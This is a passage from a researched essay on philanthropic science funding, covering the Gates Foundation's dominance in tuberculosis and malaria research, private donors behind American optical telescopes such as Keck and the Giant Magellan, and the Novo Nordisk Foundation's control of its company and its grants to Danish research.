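The foundation leads in narrower areas. Policy Cures Research's figures imply that it paid for more than half of tuberculosis vaccine research in 2022. By the same figures, it provided over 80% of the money for malaria biologics, mainly antibodies that might protect people for a season. It was also the largest funder of general technologies for making vaccines, drugs and tests that could serve many diseases.

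Impact Global Health's growth rates imply that philanthropic funders spent around $176 million on clinical development and follow-up studies in 2023. That was about a sixth of the total, a smaller share than they provided for the whole field. Trials are expensive, and NIH's grants to university scientists suit them less well, so the foundation's share might be expected to be larger there, but it concentrates on a few large trials and leaves most of the rest to others.

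The foundation's biggest bet is M72, a tuberculosis vaccine developed by the drug company GSK. A mid-stage trial found about 50% protection after three years, a remarkable result given that the only tuberculosis vaccine in general use is a century old. But most people who need a new vaccine live in poor countries, and in 2020 GSK licensed M72 to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a nonprofit created by the foundation. The foundation expected to spend $400 million on the final trial, which Impact Global Health describes as a five-year study at 60 sites in seven countries. By comparison, worldwide spending on tuberculosis vaccine research was $154 million in 2023.

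Philanthropy has been replacing public money in tuberculosis research. NIH's yearly spending fell by $80 million between 2019 and 2023, while the foundation increased its own spending by $61 million in 2023 alone. By my calculation, these changes brought the foundation's share of the field's funding to about 27%.

The foundation's share of funding is largest in the partnerships. It provided almost half of their money in 2023, over $100 million more than the next largest funder, the British government. Governments had begun to overtake philanthropy, as they usually do when a field matures, but the trend reversed. In 2017 they gave the partnerships more than philanthropic funders did for the first time, according to BioCentury's *Global increase in R&D for neglected diseases*. Britain then cut its contribution by almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2021, and Germany's research ministry reduced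 its funding from $22 million in 2018 to $4 million in 2023. Philanthropy's share of the partnerships' funding returned to about half.

The foundation provided half of the partnerships' income, but that income had fallen to less than half its 2014 level, partly because the foundation had cut its own grants. In 2023, its grants to the partnerships were more than $100 million lower than in 2018 and almost three-quarters below their 2008 peak. Anderson reports that the foundation cut them by nearly another quarter in 2024, while Britain raised its own by 55%. Because the foundation provides half of a shrinking budget, it has more power over each partnership than its global share suggests, and it can use that power by withdrawing its funding.

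### Influence over what scientists study

McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009) analysed 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion that the Gates Foundation awarded between 1998 and 2007. Their *Lancet* paper, *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, gave critics their first solid numbers. Twenty organisations received 65% of the money. International bodies such as WHO and the vaccine alliance GAVI received 40%, and recipients in the United States received 82% of the rest. Just over a third of the total paid for research, mainly on vaccines and microbicides (gels or rings meant to prevent HIV infection). The journal's editors complained that the grants did not match the diseases that do most harm to the poorest people.

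People in poor countries spent a larger share of the money than the 82% figure suggests, because American recipients included organisations such as PATH, which run projects and trials in Africa and Asia. The figure still gives some indication of who had control, since an African institute that receives part of PATH's grant carries out a plan that people in Seattle agreed on. The editors' complaint is weaker for research than for treatment, because disease burden is as rough a guide to funding research on these diseases as it is for cancer.

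WHO's malaria chief, Arata Kochi, made a more specific complaint in a 2007 memorandum to the director-general, which *The New York Times* made public in February 2008. He wrote that the foundation's growing dominance of malaria research risked stifling the range of views among scientists. He wrote that many leading researchers had become part of a "cartel", tied together by their funding and each with an interest in protecting the others' work, and that WHO was struggling to find independent reviewers. He also thought the foundation was pressing WHO to adopt treatments that it had paid scientists to test. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that it encouraged outside review and did not hold its scientists captive.

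Kochi's main example was a proposal to give infants a few doses of an old malaria drug at their routine vaccinations, whether or not they were ill. The foundation had funded the trials, and Kochi considered the evidence too weak for a recommendation. A panel of the US Institute of Medicine reviewed the trials in 2008 and concluded that the results justified further investment. WHO recommended the treatment in 2010, but for years very few countries used it.

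The foundation's scientists were probably right about the treatment, but that doesn't settle Kochi's complaint about reviewers. The foundation itself had asked for the Institute of Medicine's panel, which illustrates his difficulty in finding reviewers with no connection to it. However, his evidence was one official's experience, and he was defending his own organisation's authority. He gave no count of how many malaria scientists depended on the foundation. The conditions he described have become more common since, as the number of funders that give malaria research at least $10 million a year fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023.

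G-FINDER's figures are better evidence of agenda-setting than the grant totals or the memorandum, because they show areas of research growing and shrinking with the foundation's decisions. Spending on malaria biologics in 2022 was nearly 14 times its 2018 level, almost entirely because of the foundation. The next year it fell by 45%, to $15 million, again because of the foundation. Over five years the foundation cut its yearly grants to PATH's malaria vaccine programme from $36 million to $4.5 million, as trials of a different dosing schedule for RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, wound down. This cut accounted for a large part of the fall in malaria vaccine research worldwide.

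Some of these declines reflect success. Funding for research on pneumonia and meningitis vaccines fell from $136 million in 2013 to under $20 million in 2023, after several good vaccines had reached the market, including MenAfriVac, a meningitis vaccine for Africa that PATH and WHO developed with Gates money. A funder that wants a product has no reason to keep funding its development once it exists, whereas Wellcome or HHMI, which mainly want good biology, can support the same laboratory for decades. Scientists who work on neglected diseases therefore face more abrupt changes in funding, and they cannot always tell whether a project will end because it worked or because the foundation lost interest.

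Diseases outside the foundation's priorities are worse off. According to DNDi, the foundation's support for research on neglected tropical diseases fell by 54% between 2016 and 2020. This WHO category includes sleeping sickness and river blindness but not malaria, HIV or tuberculosis. Research on trachoma, an infection that causes blindness, received $2.6 million a year in the decade before 2021 but nothing in 2023, and no other funder stepped in.

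The foundation has meanwhile put more of its money into its own organisation, the Gates Medical Research Institute. It committed $844 million to the institute over three and a half years, up from $475 million over the previous six years. A partnership like DNDi answers to several donors and a board that none of them controls, whereas the institute lets the foundation choose a vaccine and run the trial itself. This is efficient when the foundation chooses well, but it removes the people best placed to object to a bad choice.

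### The American cuts and the closing date

In early 2025 the Trump administration froze American foreign aid and then closed USAID, the agency that handled most of it. USAID had spent only about $60 million on neglected disease research in 2023, so its closure directly removed between 1% and 2% of the field's funding. The loss was larger for some projects, including MATRIX, a five-year, $125 million programme to develop HIV prevention products for women, which the administration cancelled partway through.

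The indirect damage may be greater, because trials depend on clinics that aid pays for. Donor governments' spending on HIV in poorer countries fell by 25% in 2025, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Dropped by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). Nearly all of this money was for treatment and prevention, but a clinic that has lost its nurses cannot easily enrol patients in a vaccine trial. In May 2025 NIH also stopped issuing new grants that passed money through American universities to partners abroad, while it worked out new rules. Research on malaria and tuberculosis relies on such partners more than almost any other research does.

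European governments have not filled the gap. Britain is cutting its aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and Germany plans further cuts to global health. DNDi reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025. At the Berlin summit, von Messling told the partnerships that funders had implicitly promised to sustain good ones, but that she did not think funders could keep that promise. PATH adds that the cuts are coming as many products reach clinical trials, the most expensive stage.

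The Gates Foundation could not replace the American government as a funder of research on neglected diseases. If NIH halved its spending in this field, the loss would be about $914 million a year, more than the foundation gave to this research in 2023. The foundation's leaders have said repeatedly that no foundation can make up for lost government aid. It could still give considerably more, since this research accounted for only about a tenth of its spending in 2023.

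In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the foundation would spend about $200 billion over the next twenty years and close at the end of 2045. It had planned to continue for two decades after his death, and the new closing date gives it a reason to spend faster. The plan averages $10 billion a year. If neglected disease research kept its share of a tenth of the foundation's spending, it would receive about $1 billion a year, roughly 30% more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation.

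Wellcome and HHMI intend to last indefinitely, so they must decide how much to spend now and how much to save. The Gates Foundation plans to close instead, and there is a good case for spending sooner in a field where getting a vaccine ten years earlier saves lives. But drugs take a long time to develop. DNDi chose acoziborole in 2009, and Congo registered it 17 years later, in 2026. At that pace, a compound chosen after 2028 will still be in development when the foundation closes, and another funder will have to pay for the last and most expensive trials. Pizarro (2026), in *Global health is in crisis*, argues that poorer countries should invest more in their own research. India spent a record $89 million in 2023, the most encouraging sign of this so far, but that was about a ninth of what the Gates Foundation spent.

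## Private donors and American optical telescopes

Since the 1880s, private donors have paid for most of the largest optical telescopes that American astronomers use, though the US government spends far more on astronomy than donors do. Rich governments neglect sleeping sickness because few of their own citizens catch it, but they have no such reason to neglect astronomy.

An optical telescope collects visible light, and the area of its main mirror (or lens, in the oldest ones) mainly determines how faint an object it can detect. A 10-metre mirror has four times the area of a 5-metre one.

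| Telescope | Opened | Main donors | Gift | Width of lens or mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lick, California | 1888 | James Lick, a landowner | $700,000 | 0.9 m (lens) |
| Yerkes, Wisconsin | 1897 | Charles Yerkes, a streetcar magnate | nearly $300,000 | 1.0 m (lens) |
| Mount Wilson, California | 1917 | John Hooker and the Carnegie Institution | $45,000 from Hooker for the mirror; Carnegie paid most of the rest | 2.5 m |
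| Palomar, California | 1948 | Rockefeller's International Education Board | $6 million | 5.1 m |
| Keck I and II, Hawaii | 1993 and 1996 | W. M. Keck Foundation | $70 million for the first, about $140 million for both | 10 m each |
| Magellan (two telescopes), Chile | 2000 and 2002 | Carnegie, four universities and their donors | No single founding gift | 6.5 m each |

Apart from the Magellan pair, each of these telescopes was the largest of its kind in the world when it opened. Only the United States has had private support on this scale. The historian McCray (2003) writes in *The Contentious Role of a National Observatory* that astronomers elsewhere have relied almost entirely on governments.

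American astronomy had a professional society and a specialist journal by 1900. The Rockefeller board was one of several private funders. Donors' lead came into question only in the 1950s, when the federal government began building its own telescopes.

### The national observatory at Kitt Peak

In 1958 NSF began building a national optical observatory on Kitt Peak in Arizona, and in 1965 it added a southern one at Cerro Tololo in Chile. The Association of Universities for Research in Astronomy (AURA) ran both. Any astronomer could apply to use the telescopes, and reviewers picked the best proposals. At Palomar, Mount Wilson and Lick, most telescope time went to the observatories' own staff.

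By the end of the 1960s NSF was spending more than $10 million a year on the national optical observatories, far more than it gave to astronomy at universities. The Carnegie Institution had hoped that the Ford Foundation would pay for a copy of the Palomar telescope in the Southern Hemisphere, but that plan fell through. Ford instead gave $5 million to AURA, which ran the national observatories, for a 4-metre telescope at Cerro Tololo, and NSF matched it.

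The national observatories never overtook the private ones in telescope size. McCray (2004), in *National Observatories*, notes that the largest national mirror was four-fifths as wide as the largest private one both in the 1970s (4 metres against 5) and around 2000 (8 metres against 10). He found it hard to name many other postwar sciences in which national facilities were smaller than private ones.

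The private observatories were partly responsible for this. In 1974 Leo Goldberg, the director of Kitt Peak, encouraged his staff to plan a 25-metre telescope with 25 times the collecting area of Palomar's. The same year, AURA made Jesse Greenstein its chair. Greenstein had built up the astronomy programme at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which ran Palomar jointly with Carnegie, and he feared that national centres would ruin university astronomy. He had watched Caltech's particle physicists move to national laboratories and their accelerator close. Goldberg's head of engineering recalled Greenstein saying there would be no 25-metre telescope. AURA eventually adopted a mission statement under which the national observatories would not dominate the private ones in building larger telescopes.

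The plan shrank to 15 metres, and Kitt Peak had to share it with the universities of California and Arizona, which also wanted large telescopes of their own. In 1982 Goldberg, who had left Kitt Peak by then, predicted in a confidential letter that once those universities had private money, NSF and Congress would never provide $100 million for a national telescope. Two years later the Keck Foundation gave Caltech $70 million.

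In February 1985 NSF's new director appeared before the House committee that approved the agency's budget. The committee's chair, Edward Boland, had read a newspaper article in which Greenstein said Keck would see far beyond the Hubble Space Telescope at a fraction of the cost. Boland asked why Congress had already spent $1.175 billion on Hubble, and complained, "Astronomers will take whatever they can get and more." Nobody from NSF dared to mention the 15-metre telescope, and AURA abandoned it within two years.

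Goldberg made his prediction before the gift, so it is unusually good evidence that a donor changed what a government did. But federal budgets were also stagnant, and support for the national telescope among astronomers had been hard to find, even after a National Academy of Sciences survey ranked it highly. In 1990 Congress agreed to start funding a substitute, the two 8-metre Gemini telescopes in Hawaii and Chile, in which the United States would have a half share.

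By 2001, according to McCray, more than 75% of the light-collecting area available to American astronomers was under private control. Keck and Gemini alone give about the same figure, because Keck's two mirrors have 1.6 times the area of Gemini's and the United States had only a half share of Gemini, a ratio of about three to one. However, the percentage measures control of mirrors and is weak evidence of donors' share of the funding. McCray (2013) describes Keck as privately operated, but one of its two founding partners is the University of California, a state university.

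### Why radio and space astronomy became federal

Most American radio astronomers accepted federal facilities during the 1950s. Their science was young and owed much to wartime radar, so few of them had a rich private observatory to defend. NSF was also looking for large facilities to build, because the Atomic Energy Commission already had a monopoly on big accelerators. In the early 1970s, a national survey of astronomy chaired by Greenstein made the Very Large Array, a set of radio dishes in New Mexico, its main recommendation. Greenstein later counted this as a defeat for university astronomy.

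The array's estimated cost was at least $60 million, or about $150 million at 1985 prices. The Keck Foundation eventually gave nearly that much for its two telescopes, so a large donor could have afforded the array. The lack of established private observatories is a better explanation than cost for why radio astronomy became federally funded.

Price matters much more for space telescopes. NASA's Roman telescope, whose mirror is only 2.4 metres wide, cost $4 billion (Rabie 2026, *NASA Is Launching a $4 Billion Space Telescope on Sunday*). For fiscal 2026, Congress provided $208 million for the James Webb Space Telescope, which is already in orbit (Dalal 2026, *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Spending Bills for NSF, NASA, and DOE*). That single year of funding is about as much as the first Keck gift in today's money. NASA's astrophysics budget for the year was $1.6 billion, so donors do not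 dominate the funding of astronomy as a whole.

Price alone doesn't seem to explain why private donors fund American optical telescopes. Such telescopes cost European astronomers about as much, but European governments pay for them. The European Southern Observatory, an intergovernmental organisation, opened four 8.2-metre telescopes in Chile around 2000. The main difference seems to be that the United States had large private observatories before it had NSF, and astronomers from those observatories helped decide what NSF would build.

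Donors' wish for a monument is a weaker explanation. James Lick's tomb is beneath his telescope, and nearly every donor in the table has a telescope or an observatory named after them. This helps explain why donors prefer to fund telescopes rather than running costs such as electricity, but not why they prefer optical telescopes to radio telescopes. A radio telescope can carry a donor's name just as well, as Paul Allen's array in California does.

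Universities' desire for guaranteed observing time explains more of private donors' continued role. Observing time is scarce because a large telescope usually observes one small patch of sky at a time, and even a good site loses some nights to bad weather. A university that owns a quarter of a telescope can count on roughly a quarter of the nights, whatever outside reviewers think of its proposals, and can use them to recruit astronomers. Its president can ask a donor to pay for that advantage, whereas a gift to a national telescope would benefit the university's rivals just as much.

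The Rubin Observatory in Chile fits this explanation well. Its 8.4-metre telescope photographs the southern sky repeatedly for ten years, and its data go to a large community of astronomers, which leaves hardly any observing nights for private owners. In 2008 software developer Charles Simonyi's fund gave $20 million and Bill Gates gave $10 million, which helped the project make its mirrors years before it had federal construction money. NSF later budgeted about $473 million for construction, and the Department of Energy about $168 million for the camera. The two gifts came to less than 5% of the total, although the telescope bears Simonyi's name. Government replaced donors at Rubin much as it had in molecular biology. NSF has announced that the survey is under way.

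### Who pays to run a telescope

Running a large telescope can cost more than building it. The two Gemini telescopes cost about $184 million to build in the 1990s. NSF's *Major Facilities Overview* puts NSF's contribution to running them at $24.7 million in fiscal 2024. At that rate, NSF's contributions alone would equal the inflation-adjusted construction cost in about 14 years, and large telescopes often operate for 50.

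Donors have mostly left operating and research costs to others. Keck's founders agreed by contract that Caltech would provide the Keck Foundation's money for construction and the University of California would pay for operations for 25 years. NASA joined as a one-sixth partner in 1996. Universities pay the salaries of most of the astronomers who use Keck, and federal grants support much of their research.

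The Keck Foundation's $140 million committed a state university to decades of spending and drew in federal money. This public support was firmer than what Allen's radio array had from its public partners.

Private observatories also need expensive new cameras and spectrographs, which split light into its colours. From the early 2000s NSF helped pay for these instruments, and in return the observatories gave nights to outside astronomers. Astronomers across the country can also compete for NASA's share of observing time at Keck, and NASA supports an archive that eventually makes Keck's observations public. These arrangements cost far less than a new telescope and give outsiders some access to the largest mirrors, but only for a small share of the nights.

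The national observatories remain the main alternative for everyone else, but they depend on yearly federal budgets. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed running Gemini at about half capacity, phasing out access to the telescopes at Kitt Peak and Cerro Tololo, and handing those telescopes to other agencies or universities. It also proposed cutting funding for the smaller national telescopes and their data centre from $23.7 million to $6 million. Congress rejected most of the administration's cuts to science in January 2026, according to Dalal. A budget vote in Congress could not close Keck, but deep federal cuts would leave its astronomers with less money to analyse their observations.

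### Access that depends on an employer

An astronomer at Caltech can use Keck regularly, while an equally good one at a small college has to compete for the few nights open to outsiders. In the 1960s this gap in access was even wider. Goldberg, who had spent years at universities without large telescopes, wanted a national observatory open to everyone "on the basis of scientific merit only".

Mount Wilson and Palomar also did not officially give women observing time until the mid-1960s. Vera Rubin, after whom the new observatory is named, had already used Kitt Peak when she first observed at Palomar in 1965. She and Kent Ford measured the rotation of the Andromeda galaxy with modest telescopes at Kitt Peak and at Lowell Observatory, a private institution in Arizona. Their measurements, published in 1970, later became important evidence for dark matter.

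Greenstein defended what he called "the benevolent dictatorship of the elite". He thought the best way to get results was to give larger telescopes to the observatories that had done the best work. This argument has some merit, because finding very faint objects can take many nights spread over several years, and a committee that awards a few nights at a time may not let anyone finish. HHMI makes a similar case for its seven-year appointments. But HHMI chooses its investigators through open national competitions, whereas astronomers got access to Palomar through their jobs.

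Defenders of private telescopes also have a better reply, that outsiders lose nothing when a donor builds one. Keck would not have been built without the Keck Foundation, and astronomers with access to it have less need of the public telescopes. But outsiders did lose something if Keck helped persuade Congress not to build the 15-metre telescope, which was larger and which they could have used.

Ince, in *Size does matter in the mirror*, a review of McCray's book *Giant Telescopes*, cites McCray's view that American university astronomers, if polled, would probably have rejected some of the recent large telescopes and preferred a 1-metre telescope for every department. Donors and elite universities thus helped to make large telescopes the priority, as well as influencing who used the largest ones.

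### Two telescopes that donors have not fully funded

At today's prices, the Rockefeller gift for Palomar was worth about $115 million and the first Keck gift a little over $200 million. The next two American telescopes will each cost roughly ten or more times as much as Keck. The Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile, which belongs to a consortium of 16 universities and research institutions, will combine seven 8.4-metre mirrors into one surface about 25 metres wide. Caltech and the University of California lead the American side of the Thirty Meter Telescope, with partners in Japan, India and Canada. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, set up by a founder of Intel, pledged $200 million to that telescope in 2007.

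The Giant Magellan Telescope and the Thirty Meter Telescope both sought funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF). A National Academies survey recommended federal support for both in 2021, when the Giant Magellan was estimated to cost $2.5 billion and the Thirty Meter $3.9 billion, according to ArcaMax's *America's 'big glass' dominance*. In February 2024, NSF's governing board advised the agency to limit its contribution to $1.6 billion, enough for only one telescope. In December 2024, outside experts warned that even one could dominate the agency's limited funds, according to the American Institute of Physics.

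NSF has since changed course on the Thirty Meter Telescope:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | NSF moves the Giant Magellan into final design, the last stage before a project can seek construction money. It stops funding the Thirty Meter because it cannot afford both. |
| January 2026 | Congress tells NSF to advance both telescopes, at no cost to the federal government. |
| September 2026 | The Thirty Meter's partners fail to agree on a €1 billion Spanish offer to build it on La Palma, in the Canary Islands. |
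| November 2026 | The University of Hawaii's regents vote to reopen a path to building it on Mauna Kea. |
| December 2026 | NSF moves the Thirty Meter into final design as well. |

Hawaii's land department reproduces NSF's reasons for the first decision (Hawaii DLNR 2025). In its latest decision, NSF commits no construction money. It says that the project has no current request for any, and that it must meet quarterly targets on finance, governance and its site to stay in the design phase. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists no giant telescope among its major construction projects.

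The Thirty Meter Telescope has faced opposition as well as financial problems. Many Native Hawaiians regard Mauna Kea as sacred, and protesters blocked construction in 2015 and 2019. Dayton (2026), in *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents’ Vote*, thinks the regents' vote could bring more protests. The Spanish offer would have solved part of the financial problem and avoided the dispute, but it required a consensus that the partners could not reach, according to IAC (2026), the Spanish institute that would have hosted the telescope.

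The Giant Magellan Telescope is the better test of how much donors can pay. Its backers had put in more than $1 billion by April 2026, and 40% of its components were in production, according to Cooper's *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe* (2026). McDonald Observatory's *Giant Magellan Telescope Advances to National Science Foundation Final Design Phase* (2025) describes this as the largest private investment ever made in ground-based astronomy, but it covers only about half of the telescope's total cost of over $2 billion.

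A single donor could pay for the whole telescope. Each year, the Gates Foundation plans to spend about four times the telescope's estimated cost. But no donor with that much money has made the telescope a priority, so the project needs either Congress or many more partners. Such support has been harder to get because of a rivalry between groups of astronomers. Scientific American's *Behind Tomorrow's Telescopes* traces this rivalry to the early twentieth century. Nearly all the dozens of scientists interviewed for the article thought that the next great telescopes would be much closer to completion if the groups had not refused repeated chances to work together. Private control lets each university pursue its own telescope, and in this case it divided the available donors between two groups, neither of which could finish its project alone.

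The European Southern Observatory is building a 39-metre telescope in Chile, mostly with money from its member governments, and expects to open it in 2029. American donors may therefore stay ahead of NSF in funding large mirrors but fall behind European governments.

### The Schmidts' four observatories

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy, are paying for the Schmidt Observatory System. The website for its *Inaugural Science Symposium*, held in Florence in November 2026, describes four facilities designed to take years to build instead of decades. One is a radio telescope, the Deep Synoptic Array, and another will analyse the light of stars and galaxies with many small, repeatable units.

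The third, the Argus Array, will use 1,200 small telescopes to photograph the whole accessible northern sky at once. Together they will collect as much light as an 8-metre telescope, without the cost of casting and supporting one large mirror. The array cannot replace the Giant Magellan for every purpose, since a wide mirror also shows finer detail, but it lets a donor buy a large collecting area without waiting for Congress.

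The Schmidts are also entering space astronomy, where high costs have kept out nearly all donors. Their Lazuli telescope should launch in 2029 with a mirror about 3 metres wide, larger than Roman's (Gough 2026, *27 Exoplanet Targets for the World's First Private Space Telescope*). If it works, cost alone will no longer justify leaving space telescopes to governments.

The Argus team plans to release all its data publicly and quickly. Astronomers at small colleges could then study the same images as astronomers at Caltech, although donors and the scientists they support would still choose what to build.

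## The Novo Nordisk Foundation and Danish science

The donors behind America's large telescopes mostly gave once and left others to pay for running them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has a steadier source of money because it controls Novo Nordisk, the company that sells the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Unlike Wellcome, which sold its drug company, the Danish foundation kept control of its own. By March 2026 it was the wealthiest philanthropic foundation in the world, according to *How Novo Nordisk's profits are reshaping global health funding* (Green, 2026). In 2025 it committed DKK 11.8 billion (about €1.6 billion) to grants and philanthropic investments, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

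### Control with a minority of the shares

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is an enterprise foundation, which means that it permanently controls a business and is funded by its profits. Denmark has about 1,340 such foundations, according to Deloitte's *Fondenes strategiske valg i et samfund under forandring* (2026). The foundation's history began in 1922, when the Danish Nobel laureate August Krogh obtained the rights from a committee in Toronto to produce insulin in Scandinavia. The foundation itself dates from 1924. Its two purposes are to give its companies a stable basis for their business and research, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Owning the company is therefore part of the foundation's job as well as its source of income.

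The foundation owns its companies through Novo Holdings, an investment company that belongs entirely to it. Novo Holdings has about 28% of Novo Nordisk and 25.5% of Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microbes for industry. According to the encyclopedia entry *Novo Nordisk Foundation*, this is a minority of the capital in both companies but a majority of the votes. The difference comes from having two classes of shares, A shares with many votes and B shares with few. Suppose a foundation owns all the A shares and nothing else, the A shares make up a fraction *a* of the capital, and each carries *k* times as many votes as a B share. Then

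foundation's share of the votes = *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*).

If *k* is 10 and the A shares are a quarter of the capital, the foundation has 77% of the votes. It keeps its majority as long as the A shares are more than one-eleventh of the capital. The company can therefore sell many B shares to raise money, and nobody can take it over unless the foundation agrees.

The table follows the money through the group in 2025.

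| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk's net profit | DKK 102.4bn |
| Dividends from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis to Novo Holdings | DKK 15.4bn |
| Dividend from Novo Holdings to the foundation | DKK 6.0bn |
| Grants the foundation awarded | DKK 10.9bn |
| Grants the foundation paid out | DKK 7.7bn |

The foundation also earned DKK 1.9 billion from investments it holds jointly with Novo Holdings, so its income roughly covered what it paid out. Novo Holdings keeps much of what it receives and invests it in other companies, bonds and property. Over the past ten years, those investments have contributed about as much to its results as the dividends.

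Danish law treats this arrangement as normal. The foundation falls under Danish foundation law, and the Danish Business Authority supervises it, according to the foundation's *Apply for grants*. Its board must reserve enough money to buy new shares if the companies need capital. American rules for private foundations would normally prohibit such control, and would also require a 5% payout. The Danish foundation's 2025 payouts were 1.1% of the DKK 694 billion that Novo Holdings managed. The rate was low because about two-thirds of those assets were shares in Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, which the foundation holds mainly for control.

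Danish tax law has favoured foundations too, though governments have tried to change that. In autumn 2015 the government proposed abolishing several tax reliefs. Four deans of health faculties (Flyvbjerg, Wewer and colleagues) protested in a newspaper article in *Debate* that the changes would reduce foundations' grants by an estimated DKK 1 billion. One of the reliefs let a foundation deduct an extra 25% when it gave to causes such as health research. A foundation that earned 200 and gave away 100 could deduct 125, so it paid tax on only 75 of the 100 it kept, which helped it grow.

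Foundation ownership can be expected to last longer than other kinds, because a foundation has no heirs who might quarrel over the shares and no shareholders who could sell it. Carlsbergfondet, the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, argues that the model is an important reason why a small country like Denmark has so many globally competitive companies. But Carlsbergfondet is defending its own legal form, and old, successful examples are weak evidence because foundations whose companies failed or changed hands are easily overlooked. A fair test would start with foundation-owned companies and similar companies of the same age, then count how many in each group still had the same owner decades later. Novo's century fits the argument, but the company was also lucky to develop an extraordinarily profitable drug.

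### Grants that rose while the shares fell

The foundation awarded almost DKK 3.9 billion in 2018 and nearly DKK 10.1 billion in 2024, as Green reports. Starting from 2018 exaggerates the growth, because that year's awards were the lowest between 2016 and 2020, when they averaged about DKK 5 billion a year. The 2024 total was about double that average. Awards were DKK 9.1 billion in 2023, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Foundation Granted €1.35 Billion During 2024*. Payouts have grown more slowly, from DKK 4.6 billion in 2020 to DKK 7.7 billion in 2025, because many grants run for several years.

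Investors lost much of their faith in Novo Nordisk after it misjudged demand for Wegovy and faced cheaper competitors. Novo Holdings (2026) reported that its assets fell from DKK 1,060 billion at the end of 2024 to DKK 694 billion a year later, mainly because of Novo Nordisk's share price. Subtracting its other investments shows that its holdings in Novo Nordisk and Novonesis fell 45% over the year, from about DKK 831 billion to about DKK 456 billion. Novo Nordisk's shares closed at DKK 307.60 in Copenhagen on 4 August 2026, then fell 6% in New York to the equivalent of about DKK 287, according to Børsen's *Novo-aktien faldt 6 pct. i USA* (2026).

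Yet the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed 17% more in 2025 than in 2024, and for 2026 it expects to award about DKK 11.9 billion in grants alone and pay out up to DKK 9.8 billion. The way it decides how much to spend partly explains this. In its impact report for 2020, the foundation said it aimed to pay out 3% to 5% of its "accessible capital" each year. Accessible capital excludes the controlling stakes, the reserves set aside for the companies and money already promised to scientists. The foundation also averages it over five years, two of them forecasts. Under such a rule, a fall in Novo Nordisk's share price has little direct effect on grants.

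Share prices also depend on the profits investors expect, whereas dividends come from profits already made. The dividends Novo Holdings received from its two companies rose by DKK 2.4 billion in 2025. When Novo Nordisk buys back its own shares, Novo Holdings can also raise cash by selling it some, while still owning the same percentage of the company. These sales brought in DKK 10.1 billion in 2024 but nothing in 2025, when Novo Nordisk suspended the buybacks.

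A long decline in profits would eventually reduce grants. Novo Nordisk began 2026 expecting its sales and operating profit to fall by 4% to 12%, but in August it raised the forecast to between no change and a 6% fall (Novo Nordisk, 2026). A cut in grants would affect new applicants first. Scientists who already have grants are fairly safe, because the foundation owes them and its other recipients DKK 26.8 billion, about three and a half years of payouts at the 2025 rate, and has large investments to draw on.

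Steen Thomsen, who holds a professorship named after the foundation at Copenhagen Business School, told Green that an enterprise foundation's giving grows at about the same rate as the company's revenue. The connection is looser than that, since Novo Nordisk's sales rose by only 6% in 2025. But the foundation depends on the company for so much of its wealth that it has to worry about how the company is run. In 2025 it supported the removal of Novo Nordisk's chief executive and then disagreed with the board over its membership. Several directors left, and in November the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair. The foundation admits that this breaks the group's own governance principles and says he will stay in the company role for two or three years at most.

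### How much of Danish research it pays for

The foundation's impact report for 2020 has the best estimates of its share of research in Denmark's public sector. The estimates cover research from all funding sources, most of it done at universities and hospitals.

| Research in the Danish public sector, 2020 | Share paid for by the foundation |
|---|---|
| All subjects | 11% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 27% |
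| Natural sciences and engineering | 4% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 2% |

The share for all subjects had been 5% in 2016. In 2020 the state contributed 0.88% of Denmark's GDP, nearly seven times the foundation's 0.13%. All other foundations and private organisations together contributed 0.07%. The foundation's payouts have risen by two-thirds since 2020, so its share of health research is probably higher now, although it also spends more on nature conservation and foreign aid.

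Danish biomedicine was a mature field long before this growth. Rockefeller's share of funding for American biology fell after the war because public money grew so fast. Roughly the opposite happened in Denmark, where the public research budget grew from 2006 to 2013, then stagnated until 2017, while the foundation's income was rising.

The comparison is very different when limited to money that scientists compete for. Denmark's main public research council, the Independent Research Fund Denmark, awarded DKK 584 million to 167 projects in a single round in October 2026, according to Danmarks Frie Forskningsfond's *Mere end 584 millioner kroner til forskernes egne idéer* (2026). The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded DKK 3.1 billion in open competition in 2025, more than five times as much, though over a whole year and partly to scientists abroad. In medicine, the state's research spending agreement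 for 2026 gives the council DKK 385 million earmarked for clinical, fertility and psychiatric research, according to Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet's *Aftaler om forskning og innovation 2026-2029*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded DKK 2.9 billion for medical research in 2025. The Danish National Research Foundation, another public funder, awarded DKK 465 million across all subjects that year, according to Danmarks Grundforskningsfond's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026).

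The Danish state funds much more research than the foundation does, but most of its money goes to universities as basic funding, which pays for salaries, buildings and teaching as well as research. A Danish medical scientist with a new idea can hope for more funding from the foundation than from the public council.

### The argument at the University of Copenhagen

In 2017 the University of Copenhagen's board chose Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen as its chairman. He was then head of research at Novo Nordisk and is now the foundation's chief executive. *Friends with benefits*, an article in the university's independent newspaper, the University Post, examined the connection. By the newspaper's count, the foundation had given DKK 3.7 billion over ten years for four research centres, three of them at the university, and a national biobank.

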